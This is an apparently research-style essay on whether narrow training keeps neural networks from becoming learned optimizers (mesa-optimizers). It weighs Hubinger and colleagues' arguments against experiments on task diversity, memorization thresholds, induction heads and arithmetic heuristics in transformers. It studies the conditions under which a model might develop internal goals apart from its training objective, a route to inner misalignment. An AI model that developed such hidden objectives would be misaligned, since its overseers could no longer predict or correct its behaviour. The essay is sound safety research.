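Hubinger says his counterexample needs an environment diverse enough to include learning problems, so it gives little reason to expect search in the smallest circuit for one fixed maze. Gradient descent also doesn't select for the smallest circuit because, as Vendrov noted in a comment, it holds time and memory fixed and favors a low weight norm.

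### Search without listing the options

Vendrov used "search" for a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best. Wentworth thought this definition made search look less efficient than it is. His *general-purpose search* takes any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store when time is scarce first finds a gap in their calendar and then picks a store near where they will be, instead of comparing hundreds of complete plans.

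Heuristics make this kind of search fast, and Wentworth argued that a general procedure can produce them. One method is to ignore most of a problem's constraints and solve what remains. Ignoring the walls of a maze leaves a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line helps show which passages to try first. The A* algorithm uses estimates like this to find routes. The same heuristic works for many destinations, so a network could store it once and reuse it.

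This partly changed Vendrov's mind. He called the existence of general methods for producing heuristics a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained networks, despite the extra computation. He still rejected the compression argument for the networks of the time. Researchers have since looked for internal search in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

Wentworth and Vendrov also never agreed on what counts as search. Vendrov considered A* a central example, but not methods that calculate the best answer directly, such as the standard procedure for solving linear equations. He also thought that human problem solvers, who may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, were "not very search-like". Wentworth cared about whether a method could handle a wide range of problems, not how many candidates it evaluated. A few months later, *Searching for Search*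 (2022) concluded that researchers lacked a clear idea of what search is and knew very little about which algorithms to expect in neural networks. If a general problem solver in Wentworth's sense never compares alternatives, it might not be a learned optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define one.

Wentworth assumes that the training environment is varied enough to reward generality, so his argument seems to exclude a system with one narrow task. But he also points out that search is recursive. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and the same procedure can find each of them. Vendrov thought this would favor search only in networks that can reuse their weights in a loop. In such a network, one complicated task could supply much of the variety that Wentworth assumes, because solving it means solving many different smaller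 problems.

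## What makes a task narrow?

A developer can make a service's training narrow in at least four ways. The training can contain few *instances*, which are cases such as a single maze or chess position. The instances can be *similar*, so that a response that works in one works in many of the others. The service can be limited to a few *kinds of task*, such as translating but not playing chess. And the *task distribution*, meaning which instances come up and how often, can stay the same over time.

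People who call a chess program narrow usually mean that it performs one kind of task, but that task includes an enormous number of positions. Tromp's *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44* bases its estimate on a sample of 2 million random positions, each checked for whether it could occur in a real game. The estimate is well below the upper limit of about $1.78\times10^{46}$ that *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams* (2021) credits to a 1996 proof. No training run could include more than a tiny fraction of these positions, whereas anyone could write out a good move for every position in tic-tac-toe.

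Chess is also very stable, since its rules don't change. Its positions are similar in that they all follow the same rules, but moving one pawn a single square can change the best move.

The services in Drexler's model can be just as mixed. In his 2018 talk, he described research and development as a set of "relatively narrow technical tasks". Finding the error in a computer program would be one such task, but nearly every program is different, so a service that does only this could still have to handle an endless variety of programs. His 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute also includes new services that are "both narrow and broad", so his model doesn't limit every service to a few kinds of task.

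### Where one instance ends and another begins

Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that their definition of $N$, the number of instances in the budget model, is "somewhat vague", because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels and must choose one to count them.

They compare two imaginary environments. One always has the same high-level features but completely random low-level features. The other has two categories of instances that differ from each other but are each fairly uniform. It is unclear which has the larger $N$. A game that generates a new random maze for each attempt resembles the first environment, and a program that reads handwritten digits and recognizes spoken ones resembles the second. The maze game has more instances if every layout counts, but the digit program has more if only broad categories count.

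The footnote suggests holding $N$ constant on every level except one and asking what happens as variety on that level changes. This works for comparing 10 mazes with 1,000, but it doesn't help much with comparing a maze solver to a translator. A developer would have to make that kind of comparison to decide which services are narrow enough to be safe.

### Training on part of a sphere

Researchers can also vary how similar tasks are without changing their number. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, using a setting where similarity is defined exactly. They studied *in-context learning*, in which a network adapts to a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

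Each of their tasks was a linear function of 10 numbers. Ten coefficients, written together as $w$, define the function, and the output for an input $x$ is

$$y=w\cdot x+\epsilon,$$

which means multiplying each input number by its coefficient, adding up the results, and adding some random noise $\epsilon$ (zero in the main experiment). A transformer received up to 50 inputs, along with the outputs for all but the last, and had to predict the missing output. It never saw the coefficients. By everyday standards this is only one kind of task, and each function is an instance of it.

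Ten coefficients also describe an arrow in 10-dimensional space. The researchers gave every arrow a length of 1, so their tips all lie on a sphere, and arrows that point in similar directions represent similar functions. They chose one direction as the pole and drew training functions only from a *cap* around it. The cap's half-angle $\phi$ is the largest angle allowed between a function's arrow and the pole. The cap covers half the sphere at 90° and the whole sphere at 180°.

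The researchers trained 12 transformers, one for each cap size from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Every training prompt used a new function, so each model saw about 7.4 million functions. They then tested each model on narrow bands of the sphere at different distances from the pole.

Models trained on caps with a half-angle below about 120° did well on new functions from their own cap and worse on functions outside it. With caps of 45° or more, they had some success outside, but performance still declined there. Above about 120°, they did roughly equally well everywhere, including the region opposite the pole, which training had left out. With noise in the outputs (variance 0.25), the change came at about 135°.

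Caps with these angles cover very large shares of the sphere. In 10 dimensions most of the surface lies near the equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94% of it and a 135° cap more than 99%. The paper doesn't give these percentages, but they follow from the geometry. Even a 105° cap, which covers about 78%, left a model specialized. This is encouraging for anyone hoping that restricted training keeps a network specialized, since the restriction didn't have to be severe.

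The share of the surface doesn't seem to explain the change, though. The change still came at about 120° when the functions had only 3 coefficients, and a 120° cap covers just 75% of the sphere in 3 dimensions. The angle was also about the same in networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers.

Surprisingly, some models trained on part of the sphere learned to handle all of it. The best possible predictor for the training functions always chooses a function inside the cap, whatever the examples suggest, because every training function came from there. It therefore fails badly on functions far outside. The transformers could beat that predictor outside the cap only because they hadn't fully fitted the training distribution. So the base objective did not require the general solution, and something else about training must have favored it. A preference for simple solutions is one candidate, but the paper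 leaves the question open.

Goddard and colleagues measured prediction errors. Their results show when a network specializes, but don't show whether any of the networks compared alternatives internally.

### Few tasks or similar tasks

The 12 models had a practically unlimited supply of training functions. To separate the number of functions from their spread, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more models. They combined the 12 half-angles with 10 different numbers of functions, doubling from 4 to 2,048, and trained four models for each combination. They counted a model as generalizing if its error was less than 1% of the largest possible error. Three regimes appeared:

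- With few functions, the models fitted their training data but failed on new functions, even ones from the same cap.
- With many functions from a small cap, they handled new functions from that cap and failed outside it.
- With many functions from a large cap, they handled the whole sphere.

The boundary for success on the far side of the sphere ran diagonally across the grid, so the spread a model needed depended on how many functions it trained on. Models trained on a few functions scattered over a large cap did poorly even inside the cap, which suggests the density of training functions also matters.

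Counting training tasks therefore can't show how narrow the training was. In experiments that vary only the number of tasks, such as those in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), transformers shift from memorizing to generalizing as the number grows. But a model that has stopped memorizing can still be limited to a small range of similar tasks.

### When specialization performs better

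Narrow training also improved performance in some cases. Goddard and colleagues compared their models with ordinary least squares, the standard formula for fitting a linear function to data. Least squares makes no assumption about which functions are likely, and it can't determine 10 coefficients from fewer than 10 examples. The specialized models had learned which functions were likely, and they beat least squares on functions from their own cap when examples were few. This held for caps up to about 120° according to the paper's text, but up to about 90° according to a figure caption.

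With plenty of examples, specialization hurt the most specialized model, which was trained on the 15° cap. It did worse than least squares even on functions from that cap. Models above the threshold performed about as well as least squares, except that their error didn't fall to exactly zero after 10 noiseless examples.

Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, found a related advantage by analyzing a simplified transformer mathematically. They could set the number of training functions separately from how strongly those functions concentrated in a few directions. With few training functions, concentrating them more than the test functions could lower test error. Too much concentration raised the error, and the advantage faded as the number of training functions grew. Adding more functions could help or harm,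 depending on how well the training functions matched the test functions.

These results weaken the objection that developers always give up performance by choosing narrow services. At least for linear functions, a developer who has few training tasks, or whose service must respond after seeing very little data, may prefer a specialized model even apart from safety. This advantage might not carry over to large language models, which get much of their knowledge from broad training.

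### Measuring similarity outside the sphere

The 120° threshold changes with the experimental setup. Goddard and colleagues repeated the experiment using a small nonlinear network, described by 12 numbers, as the function to learn. When they drew all 12 numbers from one sphere, the change came at about 60°. When they drew the numbers for the network's two layers from separate spheres, it came at about 135°. The functions had the same form in both cases, so the threshold depended on how the researchers set up the space of tasks. When they instead restricted the inputs $x$ and left the functions unrestricted, a less distinct change appeared at about 105°.

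A natural measure of the similarity between two linear functions is the angle between the vectors that represent them. According to the paper, it is less clear what measure to use for other problems. For example, there is no obvious way to assign an angle to the difference between translating a contract and translating a poem.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer a different criterion, based on which directions the training tasks cover. They prove, for a simplified transformer with very long prompts, that training on several groups of linear functions lets the network handle any mixture of them, including mixtures that had zero probability in training. It can't handle functions outside the combined groups. If the training functions span $q$ dimensions and the test functions lie at an angle $\theta$ away from them, the expected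 squared error is

$$q\sin^2(\theta)+\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the unavoidable noise. For example, if no training function ever used the tenth input, the network would fail on functions that depend on it. Tests with a small GPT-2-style transformer gave a similar pattern.

The functions in even a 15° cap span all 10 dimensions, but the model that Goddard and colleagues trained on such a cap did not generalize to the rest of the sphere. Covering every direction may be necessary for generalization, but it evidently isn't enough for an ordinary transformer.

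### Different kinds of task

Kwon and colleagues point out that researchers use "task diversity" for both the number of functions from one class, such as linear functions, and the number of different function classes. Only the second resembles what most people mean by adding kinds of task to a service.

Adding function classes can make training easier. *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024) found that networks learning a mixture of classes got through the long early period of slow progress sooner than networks learning a single class. Kwon and colleagues explain this with their simplified transformer, which first learns what the classes share and then quickly learns the rest. The speedup disappears when the classes share no structure. The budget model leaves out this kind of sharing.

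Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, found that the choice of training tasks could matter more than the number of tasks. They trained small transformers on 1 to 16 kinds of operation on whole numbers, such as addition, multiplication and reversing digits. They then gave each model 20 examples of a new task, which was to name the number just before a given one.

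Accuracy was 0.3% for the model trained on 4 kinds of task and 72% for the model trained on 8. But the larger set included naming the number just *after* a given one. When the researchers removed that task, accuracy fell to 17%. Training on 16 kinds, including the related task, gave only 21%, or 36% with twice as much training.

The results varied a lot between runs. All the models in the main comparison had the same number of training steps, so those trained on more kinds of task practiced each one less. Still, one related task had a large effect, which is a reason not to judge a service's breadth by counting its functions.

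### Conditions that change

A task distribution can change even if the service keeps doing the same job. A fraud classifier still labels payments in its tenth year, but the payments and the frauds have changed since its first. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, 2025) reports experiments in which transformers that fit polynomials nearly perfectly got sharply worse when the inputs or the functions shifted.

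Driving regulations address this by defining conditions in advance. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. The rules cover systems that can perform the entire driving task within a defined "operational design domain", according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

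Limiting a self-driving car's domain to dry highways in daylight makes the instances more similar and the distribution more stable, but the number of distinct traffic situations is still practically unlimited. The domain also does not determine how varied the training is, since a manufacturer could train the car on every road in the country and then restrict where it may drive.

### Some services compared

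The ratings in this table are judgments, and dividing the work differently would change some of them. They describe the job each service does, and a service's training could be broader or narrower than its job.

| Service | Number of instances | Similarity of instances | Kinds of task | Stability over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe player | Few | High | One | Very high |
| Sokoban player | Very many | Same rules, but different solutions | One | Very high |
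| Card-fraud classifier | Very many | Mostly high, with unusual exceptions | One | Low, because fraudsters adapt |
| Translator | Practically unlimited | Low, since texts can be about anything | One, or many if each pair of languages counts | Moderate, because language changes slowly |
| Driving system in a limited area | Practically unlimited | High in routine traffic, low in rare situations | One, or several if parking and merging count separately | Moderate, because roads and traffic change |

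Only tic-tac-toe is narrow in every column. The Sokoban player and the fraud classifier each perform one kind of task on a great many instances. Most payments probably need one of a few familiar responses, but two Sokoban levels can require completely different sequences of moves.

Hubinger and colleagues also discuss whether a task requires the system to predict people, which the table leaves out. People often act as optimizers, so a network that models them may learn to reason about optimization and could then reuse that ability to optimize for itself. This might apply to the driving system, which has to anticipate other drivers, and to the translator, which trains on text that people wrote. It wouldn't apply to the Sokoban player. The idea is speculative, but if it is right, two services with the same ratings could still differ in how likely they are to become learned optimizers.

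### Which kind of narrowness each argument needs

The budget argument depends on both the number of instances and how similar they are. A million payments that all call for the same response count as roughly one instance. Adding unrelated kinds of task may not strengthen the argument either, because search also requires knowledge of each new domain. So the argument should apply better to a Sokoban player than to a service that performs a hundred unrelated but simple jobs, even though most people would call the Sokoban player narrower.

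A related argument depends on how stable the task is. Hubinger and colleagues note that a learned optimizer can adjust its actions to a new situation immediately, while the base optimizer can respond only afterward, by changing the network. Training can reward this ability if it keeps presenting new situations, such as a newly generated maze for every attempt. A change that comes after training can't affect which weights gradient descent selected. But if developers keep retraining a fraud classifier on new frauds, the changes become part of training and could add to the pressure toward search.

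The compression argument depends on how much the network would otherwise have to store. Hubinger and colleagues expect the effect to be greatest in tasks with "a broad diversity of details but common high-level features", which fits chess and Sokoban. But their single long maze is narrow by all four measures, because none of them includes how complicated each instance is.

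## How much variety makes a network stop memorizing?

The budget and compression arguments both imply that storing separate answers works less well as the number of cases grows. Researchers have tested a weaker version of this by keeping the kind of task fixed and varying how many cases a network trains on. They check whether the network has learned a *memorizing solution*, which relies on stored facts about the training cases, or a *generalizing solution*, which also works on new cases. These experiments show when networks stop storing answers, but they don't show when networks become learned optimizers.

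### Thousands of linear functions

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, set up the experiment that much of the later work builds on. They drew a fixed set of linear functions, each with 8 coefficients, and trained a transformer to predict their outputs. Every training sequence used one function from the set and gave the network up to 16 inputs with slightly noisy outputs. The inputs and the noise were new each time, so only the functions repeated. They varied the number of functions but let the coefficient vectors point in any direction. Goddard and colleagues later restricted the range of directions.

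The researchers compared the network with two formulas. The memorizing formula uses a list of all the training functions and averages them, giving the most weight to those that match the examples so far. If the function with coefficients $w_i$ is on the list, its weight is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\right),$$

where $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the inputs and outputs in the sequence and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A function that misses the examples badly gets almost no weight. The generalizing formula, ridge regression, has no list. It estimates the coefficients from the examples alone, with a slight pull toward zero to allow for noise. No predictor can beat the memorizing formula on the training functions, and none can beat ridge regression on new functions from the same distribution.

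With up to about 64 training functions, the network had nearly the same error as the memorizing formula. It did as well as possible on functions it had trained on and poorly on new ones. With more functions, it behaved more like ridge regression, and at 32,768 functions it did about as well as ridge regression even on functions far from any in the training set.

To locate a threshold, Raventós and colleagues varied the amount of training. In the main runs, the network saw 128 million sequences, or about 7,800 per function when there were 16,384 functions. Training on more sequences per function should presumably help a network memorize the functions. With 1,024 to 16,384 functions it did, and the network became less like ridge regression. With 32,768 or more, doubling or quadrupling the number of sequences made the network *more* like ridge regression, even though the memorizing formula would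 have had a lower training error. The threshold therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768 functions.

The researchers tested whether the network was still memorizing but could no longer store so many functions precisely. They blurred the memorizing formula by replacing each function on its list with a range of similar functions. The network did better on new functions than the blurred formula, even when they chose the amount of blur that worked best.

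The threshold depended on the network as well as the data. For a smaller network with half as many layers, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 functions. Making the smaller network deeper or wider raised the threshold, but widening the larger one had no effect. Increasing weight decay lowered the threshold but also somewhat reduced accuracy. These results roughly fit the compression argument, since a small network has less room for a list of functions and weight decay penalizes the weights needed to store one.

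### Three outcomes with Markov chains

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked inside the networks as well as at their predictions. They used Markov chains, which are random processes where the odds of the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had 10 states, so a table of 100 probabilities describes it. They drew $K$ chains at random and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from those chains.

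A network can count how often each state has appeared or track which states follow which. It can predict directly from either kind of statistic, which works for any chain, or use the statistic to recognize which training chain produced the sequence and then recall that chain's probabilities. The researchers found a phase of training that matched each of these four strategies. Recognizing a familiar chain takes fewer observations than estimating its probabilities from scratch.

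All the networks began by counting states. What they did next depended on the number of chains.

| Number of training chains | After the initial counting phase |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The network memorizes the chains and never handles new ones well |
| About 94 to 7,000 | The network learns to predict new chains, then later switches to memorizing the training chains |
| Above about 7,000 (estimated) | The network learns to predict new chains and continues to do so |

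The middle outcome is called *transient generalization*. At some point in training, the network handles new chains as well as any predictor could. With more training on the same chains, it does worse on new ones, even though its training error improves.

The lower threshold is a direct measurement, but the upper one is an extrapolation. Gibson and colleagues measured how long generalization lasted before the training error fell below what is possible without memorizing. This time grew roughly as

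$$\frac{1}{(K_2^*-K)^2},$$

where $K_2^*$ is the upper threshold, and the best fit put $K_2^*$ at about 7,000. According to this formula, halving the distance to the threshold makes generalization last four times as long, so networks near the threshold would take too long to train for a direct check. A second method used the share of chains that a network eventually memorizes. This share falls steadily beyond about 256 chains, and extending the line to zero gives about 5,000. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both assume that the trend continues past the data.

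### How the networks memorized and generalized

To find the parts responsible, the researchers replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed.

Networks that generalized used an *induction head*, a circuit that researchers had previously found in large language models. It consists of two attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the input. The first layer records, at each position, which state came just before. The second finds the positions where that earlier state matches the current one, and averages the states that appear there. For example, if the current state is B, and B has already appeared four times, followed three times by A and once by C, the circuit gives A a probability of about 75%. It uses no stored information about particular chains, so it works equally well on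 new ones.

Networks that memorized used what Gibson and colleagues call a *task recognition head*. It encodes each pair of neighboring states and averages the codes over the whole sequence to produce a *task vector*, a list of numbers that indicates which chain the sequence came from. The last part of the network combines the task vector with the current state and outputs the stored probabilities. To test this, the researchers took the task vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another chain. The network's predictions then followed the first chain.

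This second circuit can also generalize. In a simplified version with a large enough task vector and enough training chains, the circuit learned to estimate probabilities for chains outside its training set. Finding a task recognition head therefore isn't enough to show that a network memorizes.

The induction head also gives some evidence on what gradient descent can reach in small steps. Training built it even though each of its two layers is almost useless without the other, as half a maze solver would be. Using a simplified network, Gibson and colleagues traced this to two weak statistical regularities in the sequences, which happened to give each layer a slight benefit on its own. When they removed one of these regularities, the matching layer developed more slowly at first. Gradient descent can evidently build some mechanisms of this kind, but here it depended on a lucky feature of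 the data. It is unknown whether the parts of a search procedure would get similar help.

### Learning speed and storage

Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to competition between the two circuits. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorizing takes longer as that number grows. The circuit that predicts better early on gets more influence over the output, and so receives more of the subsequent training. The other circuit then stalls, even if it would eventually have predicted better. Below about 94 chains, the memorizing circuit predicts better early on.

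Two experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers slowed the learning of the induction head by reducing the training updates to its first layer, without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. In the other, they gave the network the true identity of each chain, which sped up memorizing, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The first result is cleaner evidence, because supplying the identity makes memorizing easier as well as faster.

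Chance also matters near the threshold. When the researchers trained 64 networks on 94 chains, changing only the random seed, most either formed an induction head early or still had none after 50,000 training steps. Two networks with the same design and the same training chains can therefore learn quite different solutions.

Limited storage probably causes the upper threshold. Once there are enough chains, the network can no longer store all their probabilities and retrieve them reliably, so memorizing stops being better than generalizing. In a stripped-down model of the task recognition head, removing one layer from the part that converts the task vector into probabilities lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, and enlarging the task vector raised it steeply. Changing the part that encodes pairs of states made little difference. The bottleneck therefore seems to be recalling the probabilities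 rather than recognizing the chain.

### Balancing fit against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* explains the switch between solutions without referring to circuits. It models training as a comparison between a memorizing predictor, which fits the training data better, and a generalizing predictor, which is simpler. The log-odds in favor of memorizing after $t$ training steps are

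$$\eta=\gamma\,t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\right).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average training error is than the generalizing predictor's. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the description lengths of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. The constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly further training stops adding evidence, $\beta$ controls how heavily complexity counts, and $\gamma$ sets the overall scale. In the model, the network's output is a blend of the two predictors, with a share of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ for the memorizing one.

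Early in training, $t$ is small and the complexity term dominates. The generalizing predictor is favored because its description doesn't include a list of training cases. As training continues, the first term grows until the better fit outweighs the extra complexity. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time of the switch:

$$t^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

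This time can grow quickly. Suppose, as a made-up example, that $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the exponent is 2, and that the complexity term is 50 and the advantage in fit, $\Delta L$, is 0.5. The switch then comes after 10,000 steps. If doubling the number of training cases doubles the complexity term and halves $\Delta L$, the switch comes after 160,000 steps, 16 times as long. If the two predictors become almost identical, $\Delta L$ approaches zero and the switch may never come.

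The researchers tested the formula on linear functions, classification, and predicting draws from urns of colored balls. They fitted its three constants to the outputs of some networks, then checked the formula on conditions they had left out of the fitting. It matched closely, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 for linear functions, where 1 is a perfect match. Networks with wider internal layers memorized more, which appeared in the formula as a smaller penalty for complexity.

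The paper didn't apply the formula to Markov chains, where there are four strategies to compare instead of two, but the formula explains the middle range of Gibson and colleagues' results well. In that range, the simple, general solution appears first, and the better-fitting one replaces it after a delay that grows rapidly with the number of chains.

The formula works less well at the two thresholds. It gives one answer for a given number of chains and training steps, so it can't explain why networks trained on the same 94 chains split into two groups. Slowing the induction head also moved the lower threshold, even though this changed neither the complexity of the two solutions nor how well they could fit the data. At the upper threshold, the formula predicts that memorizing eventually wins as long as it fits the training data better, which it presumably still would at 7,000 chains. If Gibson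 and colleagues are right about storage, a network without enough room never reaches the memorizing solution. The balance of fit and complexity seems to describe well which solution a network moves toward, but it poorly predicts whether the network can reach it.

Raventós and colleagues' claim that more training above their threshold only brings a network closer to the generalizing formula is also disputed. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports a slow drift toward memorizing even with many training cases, at least in the urn task. When Raventós and colleagues looked for such a drift with linear functions, training their small network four times as long did not move the threshold. That may not have been long enough, given how fast the predicted delay before memorizing grows, and nobody has shown that a network above the threshold would generalize forever.

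### A transition that theory can derive

For a simple enough network, the transition follows from mathematics. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, studied a single attention layer without the nonlinear steps of an ordinary transformer. They trained it on $k$ linear functions with $d$ coefficients each and compared its error on new functions with its error on the training functions. When training data are plentiful and the sequences are long, the difference approaches

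$$\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\left(1+\frac{c\rho}{1+\rho}\right)\quad\text{if } k<d,$$

and zero if $k>d$. Here $\rho$ is the variance of the noise, and $c$ depends on the amount of training data relative to the length of the sequences. The layer stops depending on which functions it trained on once there are more functions than dimensions. With 100 coefficients, for example, 50 functions leave half of the original gap and 101 leave none. With limited data, the gap shrinks gradually, roughly in proportion to $d/k$.

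A pure memorizer does well on a new function only if some training function is close to it, and the number of training functions needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The trained layer generalizes with far fewer.

In the 2023 experiments by Raventós and colleagues, the number of functions that transformers needed also grew in proportion to the dimension. The thresholds were roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 functions for 8, 16 and 32 coefficients, or about 2,000 functions per dimension, whereas the linear layer needs only one. Storage capacity may explain much of the difference. A set of $d$ functions contains $d^2$ coefficients, about as many as the linear layer has relevant weights, so the layer cannot store more functions than that. A transformer with several layers can store many more.

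Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, extended this kind of theory to nonlinear functions and found that the order of operations inside the network matters. They compared two designs, each with one attention layer. One converts the inputs into a fixed set of nonlinear features before attention, and the other applies a learned nonlinear curve after attention. The fixed-feature design could achieve lower error on its training functions when it had few functions and plenty of data, but the learned-curve design usually needed less training data.

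What counts as "many" functions also depends on the design. For the learned curve, the theory compares the number of functions with the number of inputs, and for the fixed features, with the number of features, which can be much larger. With 100 inputs, there are 5,149 first- and second-degree features in total, so 1,000 functions would be many for the learned curve but few for the fixed features. The derivation uses a method from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, but its predictions closely matched simulations.

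*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) describes exactly how a linear attention layer changes during training. Training corrects the weights faster in some directions than in others, depending on the data. If there are half as many training sequences as relevant weights, half of the directions get no correction from the data. Every sequence in the model has its own function, so the model can't show a network switching from generalizing to memorizing after long training on the same set. The best evidence for that switch still comes from experiments.

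### From small experiments to real services

These thresholds vary too much to guide developers. The same two-layer network has one threshold near 94 chains and probably another in the thousands, and the number of linear functions needed per dimension differs by a factor of about 2,000 between network designs. All the experiments used small networks and artificial tasks in which researchers could calculate the best possible answer. Language has no obvious equivalent of a list of functions, and Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them.

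It is also hard to say which side of a threshold a real service would be on. A fraud classifier may train on many millions of payments, far more cases than any of these experiments used. But its network may also be much larger, and larger networks can memorize more. Many of the payments also call for the same response, so there could be far fewer distinct cases than records.

In the budget model, longer training never weakens the case for search, but in these experiments, longer training on a fixed set of cases could replace a general procedure with stored answers. The budget model leaves this out because it treats extra training as equally useful for both options, whereas a real network may learn the general procedure first and then improve its score by memorizing. To find out which solution a service uses, a developer would have to test the final network on new cases, because the size of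 the training set and a test halfway through training wouldn't be enough to tell.

A network can't switch to memorizing in this way if its training cases never repeat. A program that generates a new maze for every attempt provides an effectively unlimited number of cases of one kind of task. The experiments therefore give some support to the claim that narrow training favors stored answers, but only when "narrow" means a small, fixed set of cases. Restricting a service to one kind of task doesn't by itself favor stored answers, because a few thousand cases of a single task were enough to make some of these networks generalize.

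## Is a network that generalizes therefore an optimizer?

Networks trained on enough linear functions or Markov chains went on to handle new ones, but this doesn't show that they had become optimizers. Varied training produces networks that generalize, and search is one kind of solution that generalizes well. Other kinds generalize too, and a network may have learned one of those instead.

Hubinger and colleagues expect networks trained in varied environments to use search because they think search is an efficient way to generalize. That leaves open whether another way is more efficient, so they don't conclude that a network must be an optimizer because it generalizes.

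Success on new cases is weak evidence of search, because it rules out pure memorizing. Suppose someone thinks, before testing a network, that there is a 40% chance it memorizes, a 10% chance it searches and a 50% chance it has some other general solution. If it then does well on new cases, and any general solution would have done so, the chance of search rises from 10% to about 17%, and the chance of some other general solution rises from 50% to about 83%.

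A network can succeed on a new case in at least four ways:

- *Overlapping heuristics.* Many stored rules each cover some of the cases, and together they single out an answer.
- *A fixed algorithm.* One sequence of steps gives the answer in every case, as long division does.
- *Learning from context.* The network estimates something about the current task from its input and uses the estimate to answer.
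- *Search.* The network compares options internally, as a learned optimizer does.

Real networks can mix these, and some cases are hard to classify.

### Arithmetic from rules of thumb

Large language models train on very broad collections of text, so they are a good test of whether broad training replaces heuristics with something more systematic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how several of these models answer simple arithmetic questions. They found neurons that each respond to some pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it. No single neuron is reliable, but the correct answer usually fits more of the active patterns than any other answer does. These heuristics accounted for most of the models' accuracy.

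In a made-up example, a network adds 47 and 38. One rule responds to numbers of roughly this size and favors answers from 80 to 89. Another responds to a final 7 and a final 8 and favors answers ending in 5. Only 85 satisfies both. Ten rules for the last digit and twenty for the rough size could single out any answer from 0 to 199, including answers to sums that never appeared in training.

Simple arithmetic doesn't require search, so we can't infer from this result how the same models would handle a task where planning helps. The result does show that broadly trained models can rely on heuristics even for a task that has a short general algorithm.

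### Mazes and clock arithmetic

Many mazes can be solved with almost no thought. The walker keeps their right hand on the wall, turning right where possible, otherwise going straight, otherwise turning left, and turning back only at a dead end. If the entrance and exit are both openings in the outer wall, this always leads to the exit. It can fail if the walker starts beside a wall that isn't connected to the outer wall, because they may circle it forever.

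A network that learned this rule could solve any number of new mazes without representing a route. It checks whether the passage to the right is open, but not where it leads. A high score on new mazes therefore can't show that a network searches. Mazes with several routes to the exit are more informative, since a wall-follower will often take a long one. But even a network that always takes the shortest route might be using some other fixed procedure.

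Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, decoded a fixed algorithm in a small transformer. The network had learned to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions. It represents each number as an angle, or rather as several angles that correspond to turning around the clock at different speeds. It then combines the two inputs $a$ and $b$ with trigonometric identities such as

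$$\cos(u+v)=\cos u\cos v-\sin u\sin v,$$

which gives the cosine of the sum of two angles. Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_f \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where $f$ runs over a handful of speeds. Every term is 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. For a wrong answer, the terms take different values and partly cancel.

The training data contained only some of the possible pairs of numbers, but the algorithm works for all of them. The network calculates the answer, so it doesn't need to try out different ones. Its last step does score 113 alternatives, though, so a test that counted any scoring of alternatives as search would give a false positive.

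### Predicting from examples in the input

The induction head that Gibson and colleagues found in networks trained on Markov chains is a simple case of learning from context. It predicts from frequencies in its input without comparing possible predictions.

Learning a linear function from context is harder to classify. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a transformer does this by running gradient descent in its own layers. They conclude that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", using the 2019 paper's term for learned optimizers. If that is correct and the finding is relevant to safety, the experiments on task diversity were measuring how much variety it takes to produce a learned optimizer.

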